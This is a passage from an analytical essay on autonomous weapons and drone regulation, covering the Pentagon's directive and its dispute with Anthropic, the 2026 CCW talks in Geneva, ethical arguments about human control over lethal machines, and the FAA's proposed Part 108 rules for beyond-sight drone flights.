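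The order aims to speed up the use of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers", so it is reasonable to expect a looser directive. However, one of its definitions could support a stricter one. The order requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system is doing and correct it when necessary. After launch, nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has no radio link, so the order, taken literally, would require more supervision than the directive does. The Pentagon could avoid this by treating limits set before launch, or software fixes between missions, as enough control.

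Some members of Congress want their own safeguards. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that taking humans out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. The Senate's draft defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law and make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons. It would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive also uses that phrase, and the bill would give it the force of law without making it less vague.

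Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could help by passing a law that makes people central to decisions about force. He and Kahn are more critical of the Senate draft, which they say contains dozens of pages of very detailed regulation. The two positions are compatible because a law could set who must make a decision and let the Pentagon choose the tests, which will need to change more often.

### The dispute with Anthropic

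The AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the Pentagon then had six months to remove Anthropic's models from its systems, and that it made a replacement deal with OpenAI on the day it blacklisted Anthropic.

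Anthropic objected to the use of these weapons only until its models could reliably avoid attacking civilians or friendly soldiers (CIGI). Its position was therefore partly a judgement about whether the technology was ready, which the directive's reviewers are also supposed to assess. The two sides disagreed about whether a supplier may make that judgement itself and refuse, or whether only the government may make it.

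Both have a reasonable concern. A developer may know more than its customer about where a model fails. But a military cannot rely on a tool that a company might withdraw during an operation, and voters do not elect the company. In June the White House ordered agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that American forces depend on. It also directed them, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that show a pattern of acting against its policies, with exceptions lasting up to a year. Crowell & Moring interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The order is less explicit, and an agency might distinguish between a company that declines a use before signing a contract and one that can switch off a system later.

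Horowitz and Kahn write that the dispute was partly about the difference between Anthropic's term, "fully autonomous weapons", and the Pentagon's, "autonomous weapon systems". The directive does not use Anthropic's term, and its own includes supervised weapons such as Patriot. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that he had no problem with Anthropic's position, but that the phrase did everyone a disservice because nobody knows what it means. A contract could avoid this confusion by stating whether the software may select a target, whether a person can cancel the attack, and what happens when the link fails.

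OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon cites Directive 3000.09, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. That citation alone rules out very little, because the directive permits both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

Human Rights Watch took the Pentagon's decision as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards on weapons. The decision shows that the Pentagon will not accept these limits from a supplier, but it is weaker evidence about the limits the Pentagon will set for itself. The decision may also matter less for drones than the publicity suggested. Horowitz and Kahn note that software aboard a weapon needs to do a narrow job well, and that it is not yet clear what large language models would add. These models already matter more in planning. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks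 in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign.

### New offices for buying and using drones

The Pentagon has been trying for several years to get drones to its forces faster. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the programme faced immense technological and personnel challenges.

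Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, has gone further with reorganisation. He ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems, as *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring drones and robots into use across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives 1 October 2027 as the target date for establishing it, with help from Congress. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command. Each service will also set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that Project Agincourt's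 leaders issued two months after the announcement, setting near-term deadlines.

Hegseth wants operators, engineers and entrepreneurs to adapt drones together in fast cycles, with more decisions made near the front. Ukraine's developers keep up with new decoys and jammers this way. The directive's senior reviews do not apply to semi-autonomous drones, but a drone that selects its own targets needs two new reviews whenever the algorithm, the targets or the enemy's countermeasures change substantially. If developers made such a change every month, the three officials would have to do 24 reviews a year for one type of drone.

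Officials could respond by approving broad categories of change in advance, such as any update that keeps the same kinds of target and passes a fixed set of tests. This would work if the tests were good and somebody independent ran them. Officials could also grant waivers freely or call every change minor, but then the required reviews would rarely take place.

The Pentagon may lack the staff to do this well. The office it chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Oliverio (2026) reported this in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, citing an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending for Congress. The oversight office does not grant approvals under the directive, but the reviewers must check that each AI weapon is consistent with the department's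 responsible-AI strategy. A new command with a four-star commander and deadlines will put more pressure on the review process than a small office can easily resist.

### Whether the United States must match its rivals

Supporters of faster automation argue that rivals will remove human supervisors whatever the United States does, and that waiting for people will cause weapons to lose to faster ones. The White House order claims that competitors already use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Some senior American military leaders have said the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do (Congressional Research Service). Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy must consider what adversaries are doing.

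The claim about rivals is at least partly true, since Ukrainian investigators found no antenna for contact with an operator on the Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia. But it doesn't follow that the United States should build the same weapon. Removing the supervisor can make a weapon faster or harder to jam, but it also leads to some mistaken attacks. An army has reason to remove the supervisor if the military benefit outweighs the harm from those mistakes, even when its rivals keep theirs. A rival's actions matter to this decision only when they change the benefit or the harm.

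In defence, an enemy's use of autonomous drones often strengthens the case for American ones, because a larger enemy swarm makes automatic fire more valuable. The directive already allows for this by exempting supervised defence. In attack, the effect is much weaker. A Chinese drone that selects its own targets does not reduce the time an American operator has to look at a truck and decide whether to destroy it. Enemy jamming might reduce that time, but the enemy can jam whether or not its own drones have supervisors.

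Competition may still matter in attack if the side without supervisors can launch far more drones. An army with 500 operators who each control one drone cannot match 5,000 drones that need no operators. But if each operator can select targets for ten drones that then guide themselves, 500 operators are enough for 5,000 drones, provided that the targets do not all appear at once.

Keeping a supervisor also has military advantages besides the ability to recall some attacks. An enemy who learns what the software recognises as a tank can build decoys to match. A supervisor may notice that a dozen drones have attacked the same one. Most importantly, drones that run the same software can all make the same mistake. Suppose 200 drones attack one after another, ten seconds apart, and the software has mistaken an ally's vehicles for the enemy's. A supervisor who takes two minutes to notice and stop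 the attack has lost 12 drones and up to 12 friendly vehicles. With no supervisor, the attack could continue for 33 minutes, until all 200 have struck.

People also make terrible mistakes without software. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) draws on a former Army Ranger's experience in Afghanistan to argue for human judgement, though its title refers to a human error. Supervision is therefore useful less because people are more accurate than because they can notice a different kind of error and stop it from spreading. A supervisor with no link to the drone, no time or no independent information can't do this.

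For missions where a communications link is unlikely to survive, the United States could develop and test an unsupervised mode but keep it switched off unless a commander has authority to use it. This would answer much of the argument from competition without making unsupervised attack the normal practice. The directive already requires senior review of a weapon with such a mode, so officials could examine it in peacetime. If they waited until a rival attacked, they would probably have to rely on the waiver for urgent need and would have much less time to learn what the weapon does when it makes a mistake.

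## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty could in principle restrain all countries if each fears that its rivals will remove human supervisors first. Governments have discussed one in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and separate protocols for different kinds of weapon. One protocol, adopted in 1995, banned blinding lasers before armies had begun to use them. It is too late for such an early ban on weapons that select their own targets, because one of them, Harpy, has been in service for decades.

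In 2023 the members told a Group of Governmental Experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, circulated successive drafts. The group adopted the final version on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

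### The November 2026 conference

A review conference that opened on 16 November had to decide what to do with the experts' text. The United States wanted a non-binding document, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese account of the conference documents. The US government argued that countries could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed two years, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

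| | Document | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven-state group | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Conference decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia had said that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. European governments were divided. Three were among the seven states seeking a quick treaty. Switzerland also wanted binding rules but would accept a mixture of binding and non-binding ones. France was willing to negotiate but recognised that others were not, while Britain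 emphasised keeping everyone in agreement.

On 29 October, 163 countries in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted to urge CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine countries, including China, abstained. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single member can block negotiations.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. Supporters of a treaty first gave up a "protocol" in favour of an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November they offered to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By 3:30 the text no longer included the phrase and said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate".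 Løvold favours a treaty, but the adopted wording is consistent with this account.

The experts have a two-year mandate, for 2027 and 2028, to write the instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. That recommendation also requires consensus. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, according to Jurist. The result is a step forward in that the experts will now write the instrument itself rather than a list of its elements. However, the states that opposed a treaty have conceded nothing, and the experts have only 20 days of meetings, ten fewer than they spent on the list.

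### What the experts agreed in September

The conference also endorsed the experts' text, which describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without intervention by its operator. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, in den Bosch said for the record, hours before the group adopted the text, that whether a system fits this description depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended.

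The definition excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the timing and the specific target or group of targets. Choosing only a class of targets is not enough to exclude an attack. The Pentagon's directive makes a similar distinction, and both are hard to apply when a tank formation scatters before the drones arrive.

Under this definition, Harpy and Patriot in automatic mode are autonomous weapons. A Ukrainian drone that follows a tank its pilot has just marked probably is not. A drone that can work either way is harder to classify, because its capability fits the definition but the exclusion seems to depend on how people use it.

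In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari identifies another uncertainty in the definition. Earlier drafts covered only components functionally integrated with the weapon, whereas the final text covers those "operating together" with it. If any of several sensors in a network might supply a target, the definition could include equipment that is not a weapon. There is a reason to define the system this broadly, since the Patriot accidents began with bad information, but an army could hardly conduct a legal review of every sensor that might one day contribute to an attack.

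To keep human control, the text calls for a responsible human chain of command and suitable limits on the types of target and on the scale, duration and area of an operation. People should be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. States should guard against automation bias and against bias in data and AI models, and they cannot transfer responsibility for an attack to a machine.

Earlier drafts were stricter. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a November 2024 version that included a ban on using these weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". By January 2026 the draft required such control but no longer made clear that its absence justified a ban. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) criticised this weakness. CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text*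 (2025) still had a paragraph telling states not to make or transfer weapons that could not comply with the law, but In den Bosch removed it in the final week because some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which they associated with treaties.

### Whether a veto would satisfy the text

The definition would cover a drone that searches for armoured vehicles, announces each attack 20 seconds in advance and goes ahead unless its supervisor cancels, because it can complete an attack while the supervisor does nothing.

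The veto alone would not meet the text's requirements for control, which also include suitable limits on area and duration. The drone would probably comply on a short search of a small area without civilians, if the supervisor had a clear picture. It would not comply on a nine-hour search of a busy coast, even though the supervisor would still have the veto.

A human veto is not enough to make a drone comply with the text, and it may not be necessary. The text calls for a way to stop the weapon only where feasible, and Italy's delegate described the agreed form of control as direct or indirect. A commander could therefore argue that jamming made a veto infeasible and that strict limits set before launch provided enough control.

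The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that delegates disagreed during the final week of drafting over how much control people should keep while a weapon operates. One proposal would have required people to be able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that an air-defence operator with a few seconds to respond could not intervene meaningfully. Israel said that people could exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon, without supervising it continuously. Bangladesh worried that indirect control would make human involvement "merely remote or procedural". The Red Cross argued that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not always the weapon itself.

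Singapore's objection is right for a battery whose operator has a third of a second to judge, but it is much weaker for a drone that searches for half an hour, because someone usually has time to step in if the link works. A rule could require a veto wherever there is time to use one, and require anyone who launches without it to explain why. The September text does not go that far. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations and does not require constant direct human control.

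### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed stricter rules since 2021. They would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, they would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use, keep the weapons away from civilians, and require human supervisors who can intervene in time.

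The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) words the ban on targeting people so that it would cover any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire these weapons. It wants to limit the remaining weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. A civilian bus carrying troops becomes a target through its use, but the troops may have left it by the time the weapon arrives.

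These rules would ban an autonomous Kargu-2 that hunted soldiers. They would also rule out letting a drone choose what to hit at a petrol station, as the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia apparently did, because a petrol station is not military by nature. Harpy would mostly meet the limit on targets, but without a radio link it would fail the supervision requirement. Patriot could still fire automatically at missiles if its crew had a real chance to intervene.

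One objection to the ban is that it would protect a soldier on foot from a weapon that could lawfully kill the same soldier inside a tank. The distinction is defensible because software can recognise a tank more reliably than it can recognise a person surrendering, though the crew of a disabled tank may also want to surrender. Another objection is that an army could exploit the ban by advancing on foot. The defender could still attack with drones whose pilots choose the targets, so the ban would weaken its defence only where it had too few pilots or no working link to the drones.

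The experts did not adopt the ban on targeting people or the limit to targets that are military by nature. According to 日本時事新聞, the Red Cross also pointed out that a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was missing from the final text.

### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Governments could agree that they wanted such control without agreeing on what it meant. The questions put to delegates in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* included whether people could exercise control before a system selected its target.

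In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted a theory of free will into two conditions for human control of a machine. In that theory, a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that the person has made their own.

The first, tracking, requires the system to respond both to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts around it. Changing one fact is a useful test. Harpy would dive on a radar even if a hospital stood beside it, so it fails to track the reasons of a commander who would not attack in that case.

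The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand both what it is capable of and their own moral responsibility for what it does. An officer who only signs a form does not meet this condition, and neither does an operator whose training hid the system's weaknesses.

The Patriot system that shot down the Tornado had a human in the loop but arguably met neither condition. It could not distinguish a descending friendly jet from a missile, and its crew had been trained to trust it. An interceptor confined to airspace that its commander has closed to all other aircraft might meet both conditions, even though nobody can recall it. Little in that airspace would change the commander's mind, and the commander understands the risk.

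This analysis also explains why a supervisor needs independent information and time to cancel. When the supervisor has both, the drone and supervisor together can respond to a reason that the drone alone would miss.

The conditions do not settle how responsive a system must be, or whose reasons count when the designer, the commander and the supervisor disagree. They also need to exclude bad reasons, since a drone that carries out its operator's wish to attack civilians is under that operator's control in an ordinary sense. An inspector could test the tracking condition by adding a hospital, a surrendering soldier or a friendly vehicle to a scenario and checking whether the attack stops. Tracing is harder to test because it depends on what someone understood.

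### The argument that nobody is responsible

Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). In outline:

1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if nobody can justly take responsibility for the deaths it causes.
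2. The programmers cannot, if the weapon makes choices they could not predict and they warned the army of this.
3. The commander cannot, if the weapon's choices are outside the commander's control.
4. The machine cannot, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.

It would follow that using such a weapon is wrong.

Few people dispute the fourth premise. The second and third depend on how unpredictable the weapon is. Engineers who write criteria so broad that a friendly jet meets them can fairly share the blame, and a commander who sends Harpy over a busy coast for nine hours has chosen to take a serious risk. Sparrow anticipated the reply that commanders accept the risk when they deploy a weapon. He thought it unfair to blame them for a machine's own choices, and more unfair the more autonomous the machine is. But he had in mind machines that learn and decide in ways nobody can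 foresee, and a receiver that matches radar signals does not fit that description well.

The first premise is also too strong. A shell with a hidden defect may kill a civilian without anyone being to blame, and this does not make all artillery wrong. A more modest premise would be that an army must not use a weapon that regularly causes deaths that nobody is answerable for.

With that change, the argument supports a ban on unpredictable weapons but not on every weapon without a supervisor. The argument also raises a practical problem that better prediction would not solve. Responsibility may be divided among so many engineers, testers and officers that none of them did enough to be convicted of a crime, especially where the law requires intent or knowledge. The state can still owe compensation, but that does not punish a reckless commander.

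### The argument that machines should not decide to kill

In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). They were referring to machines that select people as targets by themselves (Digi.no, *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»*).

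The argument behind this has three premises. Killing someone is permissible only if a moral agent has considered the reasons for and against it. A machine is not a moral agent, because it can match a pattern but does not understand what a death means. When an autonomous weapon selects a person, no moral agent has considered the reasons for and against killing that person. If all three premises are true, the killing is wrong even if the machine never makes a mistake and the victim is a lawful target.

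If the first premise is true, much of ordinary war seems to be wrong too, since a gunner who shells a trench does not consider each soldier in it. Supporters can answer that the gunner has at least considered this trench, at this time, and decided to attack the people there. But a commander who sends an autonomous drone to the same trench five minutes later has considered almost as much. The argument is therefore much stronger against a drone that roams for hours and picks out people who match a profile.

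The second premise may become harder to defend as AI systems get better at reasoning about moral questions. Supporters could reply that good reasoning is not enough, because the person who decides to kill must also be able to bear guilt for it. Someone who rejects that reply would have to explain why it matters to the victim whether the killer can feel guilt.

If the argument succeeds, it also counts against some supervised weapons. When a supervisor can only veto a drone's attacks, the drone kills if the supervisor does nothing, whether the supervisor weighed the decision carefully or was looking at another screen. Only the first case satisfies the premise about moral agents, so anyone who accepts the argument should require approval, not just a veto, for attacks on people. The argument gives no reason to forbid automatic fire at missiles or uncrewed drones.

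### The argument that machines may obey the law better

The roboticist Ronald Arkin drew a nearly opposite conclusion in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers commit some unlawful killings because of fear, anger, exhaustion or a wish for revenge.
2. Machines have none of these motives, and an army can have them hold their fire at the risk of their own destruction.
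3. Software could apply the laws of war well enough to break them less often than soldiers do.
4. If it could, armies should use it to save lives.

Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a component that checks each planned attack against coded legal rules and blocks any that breaks them. Governments that disagree about a treaty accept part of the general idea that technology can help to protect civilians. The UN General Assembly's *A/RES/80/57* recognises that new technologies could help to protect them better "in certain circumstances".

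The first two premises are persuasive but leave out crimes that commanders order. A frightened soldier may shoot a civilian, but a soldier may also refuse an order to do so. A drone will carry out a criminal order unless someone has built in a safeguard that the commander cannot switch off.

The argument depends most on its third premise. It is easy to code a rule against firing within 200 metres of a marked hospital, but much harder to make a system recognise a surrender, or weigh the lives of people on a bridge against the military value of destroying it. AI has improved greatly since 2009, so critics should not assume that it will always fail at these tasks. But supporters need evidence from tests with civilians, decoys and surrendering soldiers, and Ukraine's 2026 test mainly measured whether drones could hit a vehicle. Arkin himself supported a moratorium until the technology met such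 standards.

Even if software did better than soldiers, the fourth premise would not follow, because an army can use both. It could fit the governor to a drone whose attacks a person must approve, so that either could stop an unlawful attack. If each wrongly allowed one unlawful attack in 20 and their errors were independent, together they would allow one in 400. Automation bias would make the errors less independent, and using both checks would also block more lawful attacks. Still, Arkin's argument supports adding a machine veto more strongly than it supports removing the human one.

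### The argument that existing law is enough

Russia and the United States both say no one has shown a need for new legal limits. They point out that the laws of war already apply to every weapon. Those laws forbid attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, and require commanders to take precautions. An attack that breaks them is therefore already illegal, even if an autonomous drone carries it out. The two countries argue that new rules would either add nothing or forbid lawful attacks that might spare civilians.

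Nobody in Geneva seriously disputes that existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. The claim that it is sufficient is weaker, because its general rules leave important questions open. They forbid indiscriminate attacks but do not say how long a drone may search, or how old a commander's information may be when the drone strikes. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Even the duty to review new weapons differs between countries, since it comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that Turkey and the United States, among others, have not joined. Turkey said in September that it would conduct reviews only in accordance with its own obligations.

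States have also added specific bans where general law already applied, as they did for blinding lasers. A specific rule is easier for a soldier to follow and for an outsider to invoke. The United States replies that a treaty may become outdated. This objection has some force for technical standards, but negotiators could put those in an annex that is easier to amend. It is weaker against a ban on targeting people, because such a ban does not depend on how the software works.

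The greater difficulty is getting the right countries to join, since a protocol binds only states that accept it. Løvold concludes that supporters must now look outside the CCW, where a majority of states could agree a treaty without Russia or the United States. Campaigners took this route in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel mines. Most countries joined that treaty and destroyed tens of millions of mines, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left it, citing the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise change what most armies buy, but its members would face the most pressure to leave if a neighbour outside the treaty attacked them.

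## Civil rules for flights beyond sight in the United States and Europe

A civil aviation authority can ground any company that flies drones in its airspace, whereas a treaty binds only the states that join it. It is harder for regulators to decide what to require when nobody on the ground can see the drone, including whether a person must be able to take over and who is responsible for the flight if nobody can.

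### One pilot, one drone

The main American rule for drones under 55 pounds is Part 107, which the FAA set out in the Federal Register (2016). A certified remote pilot must be in charge of each flight and able to see the drone, and nobody may pilot more than one drone at a time. The FAA can waive the sight requirement and the one-drone limit, as it did to let Matternet fly 20 drones per pilot.

Part 107 allows automated flight as long as the pilot can change the drone's route or order it to land, so it requires a human at least on the loop. The pilot's certificate doesn't guarantee flying skill, because applicants take a written test on regulations and basic aviation knowledge but no flying test.

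### What Part 108 would change

On 7 August 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed Part 108, a general rule for flights beyond sight. Drones would take off from sites with controlled access and fly at or below 400 feet, and some could weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load. The FAA would stop granting Part 107 waivers for such flights.

Operators would need a permit or a certificate. A permit would last two years and cover one kind of lower-risk work. DroneXL's guide to the proposal (2025) lists the limits for most permits, and *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) gives similar ones.

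| Permit | Active drones | Maximum weight | Densest area allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 | 55 lb | Category 3 |
| Aerial surveying | 25 | 110 lb | Category 3 |
| Civic interest, such as fire response | 25 | 110 lb | Category 3, or any to save lives |
| Demonstrations | 50 | 110 lb | Category 2 |
| Farming | 10 | 1,320 lb | Category 1 |
| Training | 10 | 1,320 lb | Category 1 |
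| Recreation | 1 | 55 lb | Category 3 |

The categories run from 1 (the emptiest areas) to 5 (the densest) and rely on population estimates from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Zoldi's account of an industry meeting, *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, reports that drone operators complained that the data are too coarse and could put a university campus in Category 5.

A certificate would require a more thorough FAA review, but it would remove the cap on fleet size and allow heavier delivery drones. Its holder would need a training programme and a safety management system, a formal process for finding and correcting hazards. Wing's plan for Dallas and Fort Worth, with up to 75 nests of up to 24 drones each, would far exceed the permit limit and need a certificate.

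The proposal divides the pilot's job between two people, neither of whom needs a pilot's certificate. The operations supervisor runs the whole programme and is directly responsible for its safety and security, with "the final authority" on both. The flight coordinator oversees the flights and intervenes if necessary. A coordinator needs five hours' experience with the same make and model in the past year, and may work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week. People are poor at watching automation that rarely needs help, and 14 hours is a long time to do it.

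The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists an operations supervisor and a coordinator as requirements for certificate holders. According to DroneXL, however, an operator needs a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions require one. If the FAA accepted a drone whose instructions did not require one, a company could fly it with nobody watching, and the drone would then be fully autonomous. The operations supervisor would still be responsible for the flight but might not know it was taking place.

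### Commands without a joystick

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would require drones to have what the agency calls simplified user interaction. The proposal "would not permit pilot-in-the-loop designs that rely on manual control", which rules out sticks, throttles and the hand controllers that hobbyists use. A coordinator could use buttons, knobs or a touchscreen for "simple commands such as changes in air speed, altitude, and heading". If a coordinator told a drone to climb 50 feet, for example, the software would work out how fast to spin each motor. People would keep some control over navigation, but software would handle all flight control.

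The FAA gives its reasons in the preamble, the explanation before the rule's text. It argues that as drones become more autonomous, "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease". It also says that companies increasingly depend on technology, "rather than human interaction or intervention", to keep flights safe, partly because a drone has no responsible person aboard to take control. In the FAA's view, testing a pilot's knowledge makes sense for a small drone flown by hand, but the safety of a highly automated drone depends on its design and on the company that runs it.

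The argument about where safety comes from in a delivery fleet is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the fleet would be as safe without pilots. Companies built their safety records under waivers and exemptions that generally required a certified pilot on duty, so those records are weak evidence of how safe the software would be on its own.

### Whether manual control is a safeguard

Industry groups and many operators objected that the proposal would effectively end traditional pilot-in-the-loop control, according to DLA Piper (2025). They worry that a person who can only issue high-level commands cannot correct the software when it carries them out badly. The FAA expects the automation to be reliable enough that a person will not need to.

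How much a joystick would help depends on the job. A delivery drone flying at 59 mph covers about 13 metres during a half-second radio delay, so a person steering it around an obstacle by video would always be reacting to where it used to be. A coordinator with 20 drones would have to neglect 19 of them to fly one. A joystick could not have saved the Amazon drones that shut down their propellers in the rain, but a simple order to hold or turn might have kept the second drone away from the crane. The study by Zhou and colleagues suggested that training in manual control may even interfere with supervising.

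Manual control is more valuable in inspection and rescue. An engineer who suspects a crack behind a bracket may want to move the camera a few inches to one side, and the software may have no command for that. The University of Notre Dame's *Building the Bridge to the Autonomous Sky* argues that drone work alternates between routine automation and periods that require human judgement, so rules should divide responsibility flexibly.

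A counter-proposal that DroneXL (2025) published in September would add a separate regulatory pathway for low-risk flights. A certified pilot would fly by hand or use simple preset routes, and the drone would not need Part 108's simplified controls. The rest of Part 108 would stay largely the same. This seems sensible, because a person inspecting a bridge usually flies only one drone. But a pilot watching the bridge through a forward-facing camera cannot see a helicopter approaching from the side, so even a hand-flown drone would need a way to avoid other aircraft.

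### Limits on the number of drones

Part 108 sets no single ratio of drones to people. The FAA would decide case by case whether to approve proposals to fly several drones at once. The manufacturer's instructions would state how many drones a coordinator may oversee, and an operator could not assign a coordinator more drones than one person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions, as Nilsson explains.

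Including emergencies is important because the fan-out formula omits them. The manufacturer's role is the weak point. A high ratio helps sell drones, so the FAA would need to see how the manufacturer tested it, including what happened when many drones failed together.

Operators at the meeting Zoldi described said the draft was inconsistent because it would let one person oversee a large automated fleet in some circumstances but only one drone in others, even if the drones were equally capable. Some public safety agencies, utilities and other large organisations already run hundreds of drones with central oversight under waivers. Most of the operators at the meeting said the proposed rule would force them to stop their current flights. That is a good reason for the FAA to recognise existing safety records, though people who run drone companies also have an interest in looser limits.

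### Right of way over crewed aircraft

American drones currently have to give way to every crewed aircraft. Under Part 108, a drone would still yield to any aircraft that broadcasts its position, usually through ADS-B Out, which regularly transmits the aircraft's location. But it would generally have priority over aircraft that do not broadcast. According to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), it would not have that priority in the controlled airspace around busy airports (Classes B and C), in Category 5 areas, or over aircraft taking off or landing at any airport or heliport.

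A drone can avoid an aircraft that broadcasts its position by using a radio receiver and software that steers it away. To avoid one that doesn't, it needs radar, cameras or microphones, which panellists at the industry meeting called too expensive and technically demanding for most small drones. The FAA would therefore require drones to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. Elsewhere, it would make the pilot of the non-broadcasting aircraft responsible for avoiding the drone.

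Commercial UAV News describes detect-and-avoid as the first case of the FAA regulating a machine's ability to perceive its surroundings "in a way that parallels human judgment". That may be true of a drone with cameras or radar, but a receiver detects only aircraft that broadcast their position. Near a small rural heliport, a drone would have to yield to a helicopter that is not broadcasting, which it might have no way to detect. The practical solution is to plan routes away from heliports, so the important decision again comes before take-off.

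The pilot of the silent aircraft may have just as much trouble spotting the drone. If a crop-spraying plane at 140 mph meets a drone head-on at 100 mph, the proposed maximum, they close at about 107 metres a second. FAA guidance allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and avoid it, so the pilot would have to spot the drone 1.3 km away. At that distance, a drone 1.5 metres across looks about an eighth as wide as the full moon, and the pilot is also watching for power lines. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) says that many of the proposal's provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft".

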